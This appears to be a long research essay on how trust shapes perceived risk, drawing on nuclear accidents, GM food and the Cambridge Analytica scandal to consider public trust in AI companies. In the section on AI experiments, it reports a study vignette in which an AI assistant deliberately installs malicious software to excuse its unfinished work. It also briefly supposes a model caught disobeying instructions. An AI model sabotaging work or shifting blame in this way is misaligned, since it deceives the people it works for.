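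Averaging each person's ratings over 33 hazards removes most of the random error in their answers, so that error does little to explain the weak correlation between trust and perceived risk. A better explanation is that averaging can hide opposite effects, with trust lowering perceived risk for some hazards and raising it for others. When the authorities are warning about a hazard, people who trust them may see more risk. Pauer and colleagues note that studies of climate change have sometimes found this. Likewise, an AI company that warned the public about its own technology could increase worry among people who trust the company.

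The 5 percent also describes how people differ from one another at one time, not what would happen if everyone's trust fell together. If everyone in a country distrusted AI companies equally, trust and perceived risk would not be correlated there, however much fear the distrust was causing. For a national fall in trust, the change of 0.17 points in perceived risk for each point of trust is a better guide, but only if trust is the cause.

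Sjöberg argued that trust matters so little because people may think scientists are honest and competent and still believe that a technology has effects nobody has discovered yet. In his surveys, members of the public and politicians thought that technology had many unknown effects, and this belief explained more of their perceived risk than trust did. Experts on nuclear waste, by contrast, thought that little in their field was unknown.

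Sjöberg's finding and the 2013 ratings by Fox-Glassman and Weber, in which less familiar hazards had lower perceived risk, can both be true because Sjöberg compared people while the 2013 study compared hazards. Handguns can seem riskier than a little-known chemical even if people who suspect hidden effects fear the chemical more than others do. Sjöberg's argument also applies to AI, since a company could be completely honest about its tests and still release a model that behaves in ways the tests did not reveal.

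*Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2021), a literature review, responds to this kind of criticism. It concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that researchers need to consider which form of trust people are using. If so, an average correlation across many hazards is of limited interest. The replication supports this point, because the correlation between trust and perceived risk differed considerably among its 33 hazards. But if trust matters only for some hazards, researchers need to be able to predict which ones. Felt knowledge was supposed to predict this, but it did not in the replication.

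Siegrist also concedes that most of the evidence comes from surveys, which show little about cause, and calls for experiments to test whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. Sjöberg's correlations have the same weakness. A small correlation limits how much trust can explain among the people surveyed, but it cannot show whether distrust causes fear or results from it.

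### Experiments on trust and perceived risk

An ideal experiment would lower trust in an AI company among randomly chosen participants, then measure how dangerous all participants think AI is. But it is hard to change trust alone. If participants read that a company concealed a safety failure, they learn both that the company is dishonest and that its model is unsafe. Perceived risk might then rise even if trust had no effect. A cleaner version would use a story about dishonesty unrelated to AI, such as the company cheating on its taxes. If people who read it rated AI as more dangerous than other participants did, distrust would be the likely reason.

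The AI experiments published so far test the effect of trust less directly. One experiment, conducted in April 2026 with 635 Chinese adults, varied whether the risks of AI were visible or invisible and which of six sources the information came from, including AI companies, governments and scientists (Zhang, 2026, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). The published raw data include fear of AI, and trust in AI and in science before and after. This design can show whether the source affects people's fear, but it does not vary how much people trust a given source, and the trust questions did not cover AI companies.

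*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested the reverse effect, whether warnings about risk reduce trust. People used a tool that alerted them to risks while they were talking to a chatbot. Afterwards they rated the chatbot's answers as less consistently correct than they had before, but their overall trust in chatbots did not change. If one general feeling controlled all such judgements, both should have fallen. The study compared the same people at two times, and its questions covered different periods, so something other than the warnings may have affected the answers.

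The most relevant older experiment concerns genetically modified food. In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) first measured the attitudes of 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Participants then read information attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. After evaluating a genetically modified beer or yoghurt, they rated its risks and benefits and their trust in the source.

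In a study of attitudes to genetically modified food by Frewer and colleagues, the source of information made very little difference to how people's attitudes changed. Instead, people's attitudes to the food affected how much they trusted the source. The researchers concluded that trust was not driving perceived risk, and that people judged the source's motives by what they already thought of the technology.

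This is the best experimental evidence for the reverse direction, but it was not a demanding test. The information hardly changed anyone's attitude, whichever organisation it came from, so trust had almost no change to influence. Attitudes to AI may also be less settled than those in the experiment, since many people in the Annenberg panel changed their answers about AI within months. If so, trust in whoever is talking about AI could have more influence on people's attitudes.

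Surveys that follow the same people over time can at least establish what came first. Pauer and colleagues cite one in which trust measured five months before the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan predicted how people later responded to the risk. That early trust could not have been a reaction to the accident, but it could have reflected an existing liking for nuclear power that also shaped people's later responses.

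### What to expect if trust in AI companies falls further

All three explanations are compatible with AI seeming more dangerous after trust falls. They differ on whether the loss of trust would be the cause and on who would be most affected. Sjöberg's objection leads to a fourth prediction.

| Explanation | What happens to the perceived risk of AI | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|
| Trust replaces knowledge | It rises | People who feel they know little about AI |
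| Trust replaces control | It rises | People with less control over AI than they want, especially if they meet it often |
| A general feeling produces both ratings | It rises if people have come to dislike AI, but not if they have only lost faith in a company | People whose feelings about AI have changed |
| Fear of unknown effects matters more than trust | It changes little | People who come to suspect that AI has undiscovered effects |

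In Gallup's surveys of Americans, trust in businesses' use of AI fell between 2025 and 2026, while the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose. Distrust may have made AI seem more harmful, or stories about its harms may have made people distrust the businesses, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both changes are also consistent with Sjöberg's view, provided that something other than trust accounted for most of the rise in perceived harm.

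Measuring perceived benefit would help distinguish a general dislike of AI from an effect of distrust on fear alone. People who simply like AI less should see less benefit in it as well as more risk. Interviewing the same people several times would also help, since it would show whether those who lost trust in AI companies became more afraid of AI afterwards or were more afraid to begin with.

If the whole correlation of −0.39 came from distrust making people afraid, a fall of half a standard deviation in average trust in AI companies would raise perceived risk by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That would be a large fall for a whole country, and the assumption about cause is generous given the evidence on genetically modified food. If a general dislike of AI explains part of the correlation, the rise would be smaller, and a company that won back the public's trust would reduce perceived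 risk by less.

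## Why trust is easier to lose than to build

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that bad news lowers trust more than comparable good news raises it, which psychologists call the asymmetry principle. If he is right, an AI company could behave well most of the time and still lose the public's trust, and winning it back may take longer than losing it did. The best-known evidence comes from one study of students judging a nuclear plant, and later researchers have found conditions in which the asymmetry shrinks or reverses.

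### Slovic's 45 news items

Slovic gave 103 students 45 invented news items about how managers were running a nuclear power plant. Of these, 26 were good news, such as good record-keeping, and 19 were bad news, such as poor record-keeping. For each item, the students said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers and rated the size of the change from 1 to 7.

Half of the students gave a 6 or 7, indicating a strong effect, to the news that people living near the plant had worse health than average. Only 18.3 percent gave such a high rating to the news that local people had better health than average. Even the most effective good news, that a citizens' board had the legal power to close the plant, got a 6 or 7 from only 38.4 percent.

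Counting only the highest ratings could exaggerate the difference, so *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports the averages for all the ratings, with losses of trust as negative numbers. Bad news averaged −4.73 and good news 3.07. The asymmetry remained, but bad news had only about one and a half times the effect of good news.

The chart of individual items is more informative than the averages. Falsified records and employees who were drunk on the job damaged trust the most, followed closely by a cover-up and a lie to the government. A serious accident that the managers brought under control did much less damage. Among the good items, a year without safety problems and compliance with regulations had some of the smallest effects. The students seem to have expected a clean record as a minimum, and to have cared more about dishonesty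 than about accidents as such.

The two health items are unevenly matched. Nobody expects a nuclear plant to improve its neighbours' health, so better-than-average health is weak evidence of good management, whereas worse-than-average health could mean that radiation is leaking. Some of the asymmetry may therefore reflect sensible reasoning about evidence.

### Four reasons for the asymmetry

Slovic offered four explanations for why trust is easier to lose than to build. Bad events are easier to see than good ones, they carry more weight, people find sources of bad news more credible, and distrust tends to sustain itself. All four plausibly apply to AI.

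Bad events usually happen at a specific time and make the news, but good events are harder to count. Slovic wondered how many good events one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant should count as. The same question applies to a chatbot that answers millions of questions in a day without hurting anyone. Nobody reports that day, but one published conversation in which the chatbot encourages a suicide can become national news.

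Records of AI failures have the same gap. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit cases, held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them by October 2025. The database doesn't record days without incidents, so the researchers try to turn counts into rates, for example by using the number of miles self-driving cars have driven. Newspaper stories about crashes rarely include such a figure.

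But many bad events go unseen too. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the database relies on the media, which favour surprising or controversial events, and that it includes only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool may never find out why. Poor visibility therefore hides some of the companies' failures as well as their successes, and which effect is larger depends on the kind of harm.

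Bad events could weigh more because people tend to pay attention to threats, but giving them more weight could also be rational. Suppose that a well-run AI company gets through 99 months in 100 without a serious incident, and a badly run one gets through 90 (both figures are invented). Someone who starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either kind should put the chance that it is well run at 52 percent after one quiet month, but at only 9 percent after one incident. It would then take about 24 quiet months to bring the chance back to 50 percent. A quiet month is weak evidence that a company is well run, because badly run companies have many of them too.

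Slovic's evidence on credibility came from how people respond to animal tests of chemicals. The AI equivalent is a company announcing that its model passed a safety test, compared with an outside researcher announcing that it failed. The company has a product to sell, and Eiser and White expect people to see a company as biased in favour of an activity it profits from. It has no such obvious motive for publishing its own failures, so people may believe its bad news more readily than its good news.

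Distrust can sustain itself in two ways. People who distrust AI companies may avoid their products, and so miss the uneventful experiences that might change their minds. They may also interpret good news as bad. If a company doubles its safety staff, for instance, a distrustful person may conclude that its models are dangerous.

### A worked example

The effects of visibility and weight are easier to separate with numbers. Suppose that every good event people see adds 1 point to their trust in a company, and every bad event they see removes 3. These weights are invented for the example. If people see all the bad events but only some of the good ones, then:

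Change in trust = (good events × share of them that people see) − (3 × bad events)

To hold trust steady, a company needs three visible good events for each bad one. The table shows how many good events it needs in total, and what happens in a month with 20 good events and 1 bad one.

| Share of good events that people see | Good events needed to offset one bad event | Change in trust over the month |
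|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | +17 |
| 50% | 6 | +7 |
| 15% | 20 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | −1 |
| 1% | 300 | −2.8 |

If people see one good event in ten, the company loses a point of trust every month even though 20 of its 21 events are good. It could stop the decline by becoming safer or by making more of its good events visible. Raising the share that people see from 10 to 30 percent would reduce the number of good events needed to offset a bad one from 30 to 10. Reducing the weight of a bad event from 3 points to 1 would do the same.

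Trust can grow overall even under the asymmetry principle if failures are rare enough. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a computer model in which each failure by a robot had 1.5 times the effect of a success. When the simulated robot succeeded 90 percent of the time, total losses of trust were only 13 percent of total gains.

The result for an unreliable robot is harder to accept. At 30 percent reliability, the weights alone would make the losses 3.5 times the gains, but in the simulation the losses were only 0.53 times the gains. Something else in the model must have favoured the growth of trust, so the simulation is poor evidence of how people would react to frequent failures.

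### Reactions to news that people have read

Slovic's students predicted how they would react to hypothetical news, and people may misjudge their own reactions. Rating 45 items in a row could also have encouraged the students to exaggerate the contrast between good and bad news. A better test gives each person one piece of news and measures their trust afterwards.

*Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (Liang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,973 adults in China. One group read a news story about a seller of fried dough sticks who changed the frying oil every day to protect customers. Another read about a restaurant manager who broke food safety rules by not changing the oil for a long time. A control group read no story. All participants then said how much they agreed that most people in society deserve trust.

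Compared with the control group, the good story raised trust by 0.23 standard deviations and the bad story lowered it by 0.43. The difference of 0.20 was statistically significant, but its standard error was 0.09, so the true asymmetry could be much smaller or larger. The study measured trust in people generally, which one story about cooking oil should not affect much. Trust in the restaurant itself might have changed more.

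A second study, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), measured trust in a robot as people watched it work. Average trust rose 11.2 points, from 65.3 to 76.5, when the robot delivered some material successfully, then fell 19.5 points, to 57.0, when it failed. An apology with a sad face brought trust back to 65.6, about where it began. The success always came first, however, so part of the drop may have been disappointment after the success raised people's expectations.

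In these two studies, bad news had between 1.7 and 1.9 times the effect of good news, compared with 1.5 times in Slovic's. The agreement is only rough, since the researchers measured trust in different things on different scales, but it suggests that people's forecasts were not wildly wrong. It also suggests that the 3-to-1 weighting in the worked example is too high. At 2 to 1, a company whose good events are visible one time in ten would need 20 good events to offset a bad one, instead of 30. Neither study followed people for weeks afterwards, so they cannot show whether a loss of trust lasts longer than a gain.

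### Events and policies

In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) raised a different objection. Some of the 45 items described a single event, such as an accident at a plant in another state, while others described a general policy, such as careful selection and training of employees. If the bad items were usually more specific than the good ones, the study might have confused the effect of bad news with that of specific news.

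They sorted the original items into events and policies and analysed the students' ratings again. Then they wrote a new set in which this difference was clearer, and ran a second, smaller study. These are the average changes in trust for nuclear power, ignoring their direction:

| Type of news | Good news | Bad news | Bad divided by good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, original items (scale to 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 | 2.0 |
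| Policies, original items (scale to 7) | 3.64 | 4.35 | 1.2 |
| Events, new items (scale to 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| Policies, new items (scale to 3) | 1.69 | 1.68 | 1.0 |

A bad event had about twice the effect on trust of a good event in both studies. For policies, the asymmetry was small with the original items and absent with the new ones. White and Eiser attribute this difference between events and policies to how much people can learn about the managers from each item. A policy governs behaviour on many occasions, so a good policy is stronger evidence of good management than a single good deed.

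This is encouraging for AI companies, because they can announce a policy without waiting for a success. In the second study, one good policy had slightly more effect than one bad event, but in the original data the bad event had 1.4 times the effect of the policy. The participants also had no reason to doubt that the policy was real. An AI company's promise to let outsiders test every model before release might have much less effect on people who expect the company to drop it when a rival moves ahead. If the company did drop it, that would be both a new bad event and evidence of dishonesty.

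### What people already think

Nuclear power was unpopular, so bad news about it matched what many people already believed. That match may have influenced them more than the fact that the news was bad. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept news that fits one's existing beliefs, predicts that good news should have the larger effect when people like the industry.

*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) used two surveys, one on nuclear power and one on the food supply, to test how people's existing attitudes toward an industry affect their response to news about it. People who already distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did whether the news was good or bad, so good news can evidently leave distrust in place. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people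 did.

In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) extended the question to genetically modified food by surveying 396 Britons. They too found that the effect of good and bad events depended on people's prior attitudes.

The clearest reversals come from products that people like. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) first gave 235 people messages about a food additive. On average, people trusted messages that it was risky more than reassuring ones, but only those who already disliked such additives distrusted the reassuring messages. In a second experiment, with 252 people, the additive was a vitamin. Participants had more confidence in messages that fitted their attitude, and reassuring messages changed perceived risk more than alarming ones did.

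White and Eiser found something similar when they attributed the same kinds of news to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively than nuclear power. Good policies there affected trust more than bad ones did. But Eiser and White add that even in this industry, a specific bad event lowered trust more than a specific good event raised it, so confirmation bias cannot explain the whole asymmetry.

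In *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, Conchie and Burns (2008) surveyed 393 student nurses about how managers dealt with risks at work. The results were consistent with the asymmetry principle, which is further evidence that the asymmetry is not limited to nuclear power.

Given these challenges, the principle holds only in a narrower form. A single bad event lowers trust roughly twice as much as a single good event raises it, at least in the short term. Good and bad policies affect trust about equally, and good news can affect it more than bad news when people already like the industry.

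Many Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. For them, confirmation bias and the stronger pull of bad events both reinforce distrust. The minority who trust the companies may give more weight to good news. If so, the same news could widen the gap in trust between the two groups while hardly changing the national average.

Many people, however, have no opinion of a given AI company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, so they have no existing attitude for news to confirm. Their first strong impression of the company could shape how they interpret later news about it, which would make an early scandal especially damaging. None of these studies tested how first impressions of a company form.

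### Whether shared values protect trust

*The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* (2013), a Chinese review of the debate, describes an argument by the psychologists Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist that the debate concerns the wrong kind of trust. They separate confidence from social trust. Confidence depends on whether someone meets objective standards of performance, and one failure can destroy it. Social trust depends on shared values and is more resilient. On this view, the students in Slovic's study had mostly lost confidence. Other researchers make a similar distinction between competence-based and value-based trust.

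Trust based on shared values may survive failures of competence and still be very vulnerable to evidence of bad faith. Someone who believes that an AI company wants to prevent harm may treat a failed safety test as an honest mistake. But the items that damaged trust most in the 1993 study included falsified records, a cover-up and a lie to the government, which reveal more about the managers' honesty than about their skill.

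Experiments on mistakes support this reading. Eiser and White asked people how their trust in a nuclear plant's managers would change after eight events. The managers detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm, or correctly judged that all was well, and in each case they were either open with the public or not.

Whether the managers had been right made no significant difference to trust on average. Openness mattered much more. On a scale from −3 to 3, trust rose by 0.22 when managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were secretive. It fell heavily only when they had missed a real danger and concealed it. The loss was much smaller when managers openly admitted having ignored signs of corrosion that led to a toxic release.

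Being open about a false alarm raised trust more than being open about detecting a real danger. In the false-alarm item, managers had shut the plant and warned residents because of a warning system that turned out to be faulty. An AI company might gain trust in the same way if it delayed a model over an alarming test result and later explained that the test was faulty. However, Eiser and White tested only single events, and they expect people to lose patience after several false alarms. Some people might also see an AI company's warnings about its own model as a way to advertise the model's power.

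### Experiments with AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the 1993 study with AI companies. The nearest test using AI news is the American experiment in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025). Each of 1,491 adults read three short texts, on linguistics, medicine and dating. One group read about AI advances in all three fields, and the other read about scientific advances without AI. People trusted the AI advances less, and the gap was smallest for medicine and largest for dating.

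All the texts described advances, so the experiment cannot show whether bad news about AI affects trust more than good news does. It does suggest that an AI company may need a more impressive success than a conventional laboratory to gain the same trust.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested the effect of bad news but not of good news. In two preregistered experiments, Americans read about an assistant at work that was either an AI or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could blame the damage for its unfinished work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and nothing went wrong.

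In the first experiment, with 720 people, the assistant's bad behaviour lowered moral judgements of both the assistant and its group, whether that was chatbot assistants or human ones. The second, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. One AI's bad behaviour still made AIs in general seem less moral, but a human's bad behaviour did not lower judgements of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues also cite 13 earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and others, in which one AI's failure at a government welfare task affected people's views of other AIs more than a human's failure affected their views of other humans.

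If trust in companies follows the same pattern, a careful company will lose trust when its rivals fail. In the worked example, suppose four rivals each have one bad event, and each event lowers trust in the careful company by 1 point. The careful company would then need seven visible good events instead of three to recover from one failure of its own. Good behaviour might also raise trust across the industry, but the experiments included no good deeds. They also measured how moral people thought the AIs were, and people could condemn a chatbot without thinking worse of its maker.

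People may also blame a human. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), 219 participants judged an AI-assisted technician. When the technician failed, trust in the technician fell on all three measures, but trust in the AI did not change significantly. The study did not test whether the two effects differed from each other, so this is only a hint that AI escapes blame when a person is in charge. As AI systems do more work without supervision, there will less often be a person to blame.

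Bad news about a company's honesty does not always hurt it either. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) asked 401 people to judge companies that told the truth or lied about using AI. A company that falsely denied using AI drew harsher moral judgements than one that truthfully said it used none, and a feeling of betrayal explained the difference. Falsely boasting about AI had no effect. Perhaps people expect companies to exaggerate, so they learn nothing new when they discover a false boast. However, the study asked about companies that might use AI in their business, and people may be less forgiving of exaggeration about safety.

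Most evidence on good news about AI companies concerns their policies. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, participants read descriptions of companies that differed in features such as benevolence, data quality and adherence to standards. Clear explanations of the technology and attention to public feedback increased trust the most. Technical performance mattered less, because participants assumed that the products worked well enough for their own limited use. This fits the finding that good policies can build trust, but this study also didn't include a scandal for comparison.

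To test this directly, researchers would give each participant one piece of good or bad news about the same AI company, having first checked that other people considered the good and bad news equally important. The news would cover both events and policies, and researchers would measure trust in the company beforehand, immediately afterwards and some weeks later.

In August 2026 the head of Anthropic rejected a marketing campaign as a way to regain trust, saying, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A cure would be a good event that nobody could miss, but it would mainly be evidence that AI is useful and its makers are competent, and many people doubt the companies' motives more than their ability. In the 1993 study, better health near the plant impressed fewer than half as many students as did a citizens' board that could shut the plant down.

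## What happens to trust after real accidents and scandals

The experiments on good and bad news lasted minutes, and many used invented events. A real accident stays in the news for weeks, and researchers can return months later to see whether opinion has recovered. If the asymmetry principle holds outside the laboratory, trust should drop suddenly after an accident or scandal and recover slowly. Few studies can test this, because researchers must have asked the same question shortly before an unexpected event.

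### Two readings of Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, but the plant released little radiation. Slovic described in 1993 how people drew opposite lessons from the accident. Those who trusted the industry pointed out that the safety systems had shut the reactor down and contained most of the radiation. Those who distrusted it thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe, because the operators had not understood what was going wrong.

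Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, found that supporters of nuclear power took near-accidents as evidence that safety measures work, while opponents took them as evidence of danger. Both groups had facts to support their view. Opinion could divide in the same way if an AI company announced that its monitoring had caught a model disobeying instructions, with some people crediting the monitoring and others worrying about the model.

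### Swiss opinion before and after Fukushima

The safety systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan failed to prevent three reactors from melting down after an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. By chance, Siegrist and Visschers (2013, *Acceptance of nuclear power*) had surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland by post the previous autumn. They repeated the survey immediately after the accident and again in October 2011, and 463 people answered all three times.

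Average acceptance of nuclear power fell only moderately after the accident, and people's answers in the three surveys were highly correlated. People who liked nuclear power more than other respondents did before the accident usually still did afterwards, but their own views may have changed. If everyone had become less favourable by the same small amount, the average would have fallen while the correlation stayed perfect. People willing to answer three postal surveys on energy may also have firmer views than most.

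*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) reports a separate annual survey in which about 700 Swiss people a year rated their worry about radioactive contamination from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 to 5.7 in 2011. The rise was a clear break with earlier years, but modest given that three reactors had melted down. Even a modest shift can reverse a majority in a divided country. Only a month before the accident, 51.2 percent of voters in the canton of Bern had supported building a new nuclear plant.

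In their own surveys of between 657 and 1,013 people a year, Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic found that Swiss opinion recovered only slightly between 2012 and 2014. Switzerland fits the asymmetry principle better in how long the drop lasted than in how large it was.

After the Fukushima accident, some Swiss supporters of nuclear power turned against it, mainly because they now saw less benefit in it. Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 people by telephone about 15 months before the accident and again about 20 months after it (*Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*). People also saw somewhat more risk than before, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents.

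One possible explanation is that the debate after the accident made nuclear power seem unnecessary. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, describe how politicians and advisers in Germany promised that renewable energy could replace it quickly, cleanly and cheaply. People then saw little point in keeping a risky source of power. An AI accident might likewise reduce support for AI companies by starting a debate about whether anyone needs their products, even if perceived risk hardly changed.

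### Japan and Britain

Opinion changed much more in Japan. *Public perceptions of climate change and energy futures* (Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon, 2013) compared national surveys from Japan and Britain, each with a new sample of about 1,000 to 2,000 people.

| Country and view | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: current rules are sufficient to control nuclear power | 19% (January 2007) | 9% (July 2011) |
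| Japan: would support new nuclear plants if they were safer | 41% (January 2007) | 30% (July 2011) |
| Britain: very or fairly concerned about nuclear power | 54% (early 2010) | 47% (August 2011) |
| Britain: benefits of nuclear power outweigh the risks | 38% (early 2010) | 41% (August 2011) |
| Britain: risks of nuclear power outweigh the benefits | 36% (early 2010) | 28% (August 2011) |

The share of Japanese people who had confidence in the rules fell by half. Some of that loss may have come before Fukushima, because another earthquake caused a leak of radioactive water at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant later in 2007. Trust was already low after a series of accidents in the 1990s and 2000s, so it could not fall by many points. Official and private inquiries concluded that the operator, the government and the regulators could have prevented the disaster, but those findings came out in 2012,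 too late to affect the survey.

In Britain, by contrast, people seemed slightly more comfortable with nuclear power after the accident. The improvement may not be real, because the earlier surveys were in person and the 2011 survey was online, where more people answered "don't know". But a collapse like Japan's would probably still have shown up. The researchers did not repeat their British question about trust in regulation, so the evidence of stability is about attitudes to nuclear power, not trust.

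Poortinga and colleagues suggest that Britons may have thought an accident like Fukushima unlikely at home, or have felt reassured that radiation had not killed anyone. News coverage may also have mattered. Bearth and Siegrist cite research showing that British and French media treated Fukushima mainly as a natural disaster, while German and Swiss media focused on the safety of their own plants. But journalists also respond to what their audiences already believe, so the coverage may have reflected national attitudes as much as it shaped them.

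These differences suggest that an accident damages trust most among people who depend on the risk managers who failed, or on others they consider similar. Distance would protect AI companies less than it protected British nuclear operators, because Britons who use ChatGPT depend on the same company as Americans do and could not easily dismiss a serious failure as a foreign problem.

### What recovers and what does not

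Perceived risk can fall back towards its old level after an accident while other effects remain. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) reports that perceived risk in China had largely recovered, to differing degrees, in the years after Fukushima. People whose acceptance of nuclear power had fallen sharply also became much more accepting again. But people objected more than before to a plant in their own city and were much less tolerant of incidents. A public that seems to have forgiven an industry may therefore react more strongly to its next failure.

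A scare about genetically modified food had a similar effect. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* recounts a study by Frewer, Miles and Marsh, which found that perceived risk rose when the media reported worrying research and eased as coverage declined. Perceived benefit fell and stayed low for at least a year. Bearth and Siegrist add that the study found no effect on trust in regulators. In both this case and the Swiss one, the loss of perceived benefit was an important part of the damage, and a survey with questions only about danger would have missed it.

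Bearth and Siegrist use such cases to challenge what they call the "trust deficit model", in which trust is a limited resource that is steadily running out. They cite surveys showing that trust in national government had risen or held steady in most European countries and that Americans' confidence in scientists had been stable. The Pew Research Center found a continuing decline in Americans' trust in political institutions, but the decline was smaller than people believed. Other researchers reviewed international data and concluded that trust in government goes up and down, with no evidence of a steady fall.

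This is a good argument against assuming that every scandal adds to a general collapse of trust, but it is less reassuring for any particular industry. Trust in scientists can stay high while trust in nuclear operators or AI companies falls, and the Japanese figures show that trust in the regulation of one technology can drop a long way. Bearth and Siegrist do not deny this, but they object to treating a general decline as a fact and using it to explain the public's reactions.

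Bearth and Siegrist also suggest that the fear of losing trust can have effects of its own. They argue that German politicians turned against nuclear power partly because they feared voters would stop trusting them too. A vocal minority online may feed such fears. Bearth and Siegrist mention a rule of thumb that about 1 percent of people online create content, 9 percent edit it, and 90 percent only watch. Companies or politicians who judge the public mood by social media could therefore mistake a few people's anger for a broad change in public opinion.

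### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Nuclear accidents raise questions about competence, but the best-documented scandal at a technology company mainly raised questions about good faith. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, most without their consent. Facebook had known since late 2015 and had not told the affected users.

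The Ponemon Institute, an American research group, had asked people since 2011 whether they thought Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy. Lee (2018), in *Survey finds public trust in Facebook plummeted after Cambridge Analytical scandal*, reported that 27 percent thought so after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, down 52 percentage points from 2017 and compared with 67 percent in 2011. Fox News put the number of respondents at 3,000.

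Few surveys have recorded such a steep drop, but the drop probably exaggerates the change in overall trust. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 29 conducted before the scandal, only 26 percent trusted Facebook all or most of the time (Harvard Gazette, 2018). Many people seem to have believed that Facebook would protect their data even though they otherwise had little trust in the company. The scandal contradicted that belief, and Ponemon asked people about the same belief while the story was still in the news.

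Later polls show no sign of a full recovery. In November 2018, 22 percent of Americans trusted Facebook with their personal information (Fortune, 2018). George Mason University's *Americans widely distrust Facebook, TikTok and Instagram with their data* (2023) describes a November 2021 poll in which 72 percent of internet users had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their data responsibly. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so these figures cannot show whether trust rose or fell slightly in between. They also cannot isolate the effect of Cambridge Analytica, because Facebook had further problems, including a hack in September 2018 that exposed the details of up to 30 million users.

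For *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* (2025), Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues surveyed 380 American Facebook users on 7 and 8 April 2018, just before Facebook began telling users whether Cambridge Analytica had their data. They surveyed the same users again about two weeks later, when 104 had learned that they were victims. On a seven-point scale, victims' trust fell by 0.23 points relative to other users', a small effect. Among the 183 people who answered a third survey in November, this difference was no longer significant.

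The study compares victims with other users, who had also heard about the scandal, so this result doesn't show that trust recovers within six months. The first survey came three weeks after the story broke and missed the initial shock. Among users who were not victims, trust was 0.10 points lower in November than in April, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Their feelings of violation, which include anger and frustration, fell by 0.32 points over the same period, so they had calmed down but had not regained trust.

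Schlackl and colleagues also ran an experiment with 653 people and an invented social network to find out why victims' attitudes recover. Leaving a network means losing touch with friends, so most users stay. Some then think better of the company to avoid the discomfort of using a service they dislike. Others may notice they are still using it and conclude that they must not mind much. Both processes would be weaker for AI chatbots if users could easily switch to a rival.

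### AI warnings in 2026

The closest AI equivalent to these before-and-after comparisons is a pair of Quinnipiac University polls from March and September 2026, on either side of that summer's warnings about rogue agents. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between the two. This could mean that people had already made up their minds, that few had heard the warnings, or that the question could not detect their reaction.

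The least convincing of these explanations is that people have already made up their minds about AI. Swiss respondents' answers about nuclear power were highly correlated over a year that included three meltdowns. Many Americans in the Annenberg panel, however, changed their answers about AI within about four months, so opinion on AI seems less fixed than a stable average would suggest.

Few people may have heard the warnings, but the two polls cannot show how many had. Those who had heard them might also have reacted in opposite ways, leaving the average unchanged, as happened after Three Mile Island.

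The question itself is probably part of the explanation, because a person could become much more afraid of rogue agents and still expect AI to be useful at work and at home. In September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That question was much closer to the subject of the warnings, but there is no comparable figure from before the summer, so it is unclear whether concern rose. Also, with about 1,000 people in each of two polls, sampling error could easily hide a real shift of less than about four points.

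Warnings may also affect trust less than real events do. People can doubt a danger they have only been warned about, whereas the events that damaged trust in nuclear power and Facebook had already happened. The stable figures are therefore some evidence that public warnings alone do not turn Americans against AI within a few months, but weak evidence about how they would react to an accident that killed people.

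### Whether one company's failure lowers trust in the others

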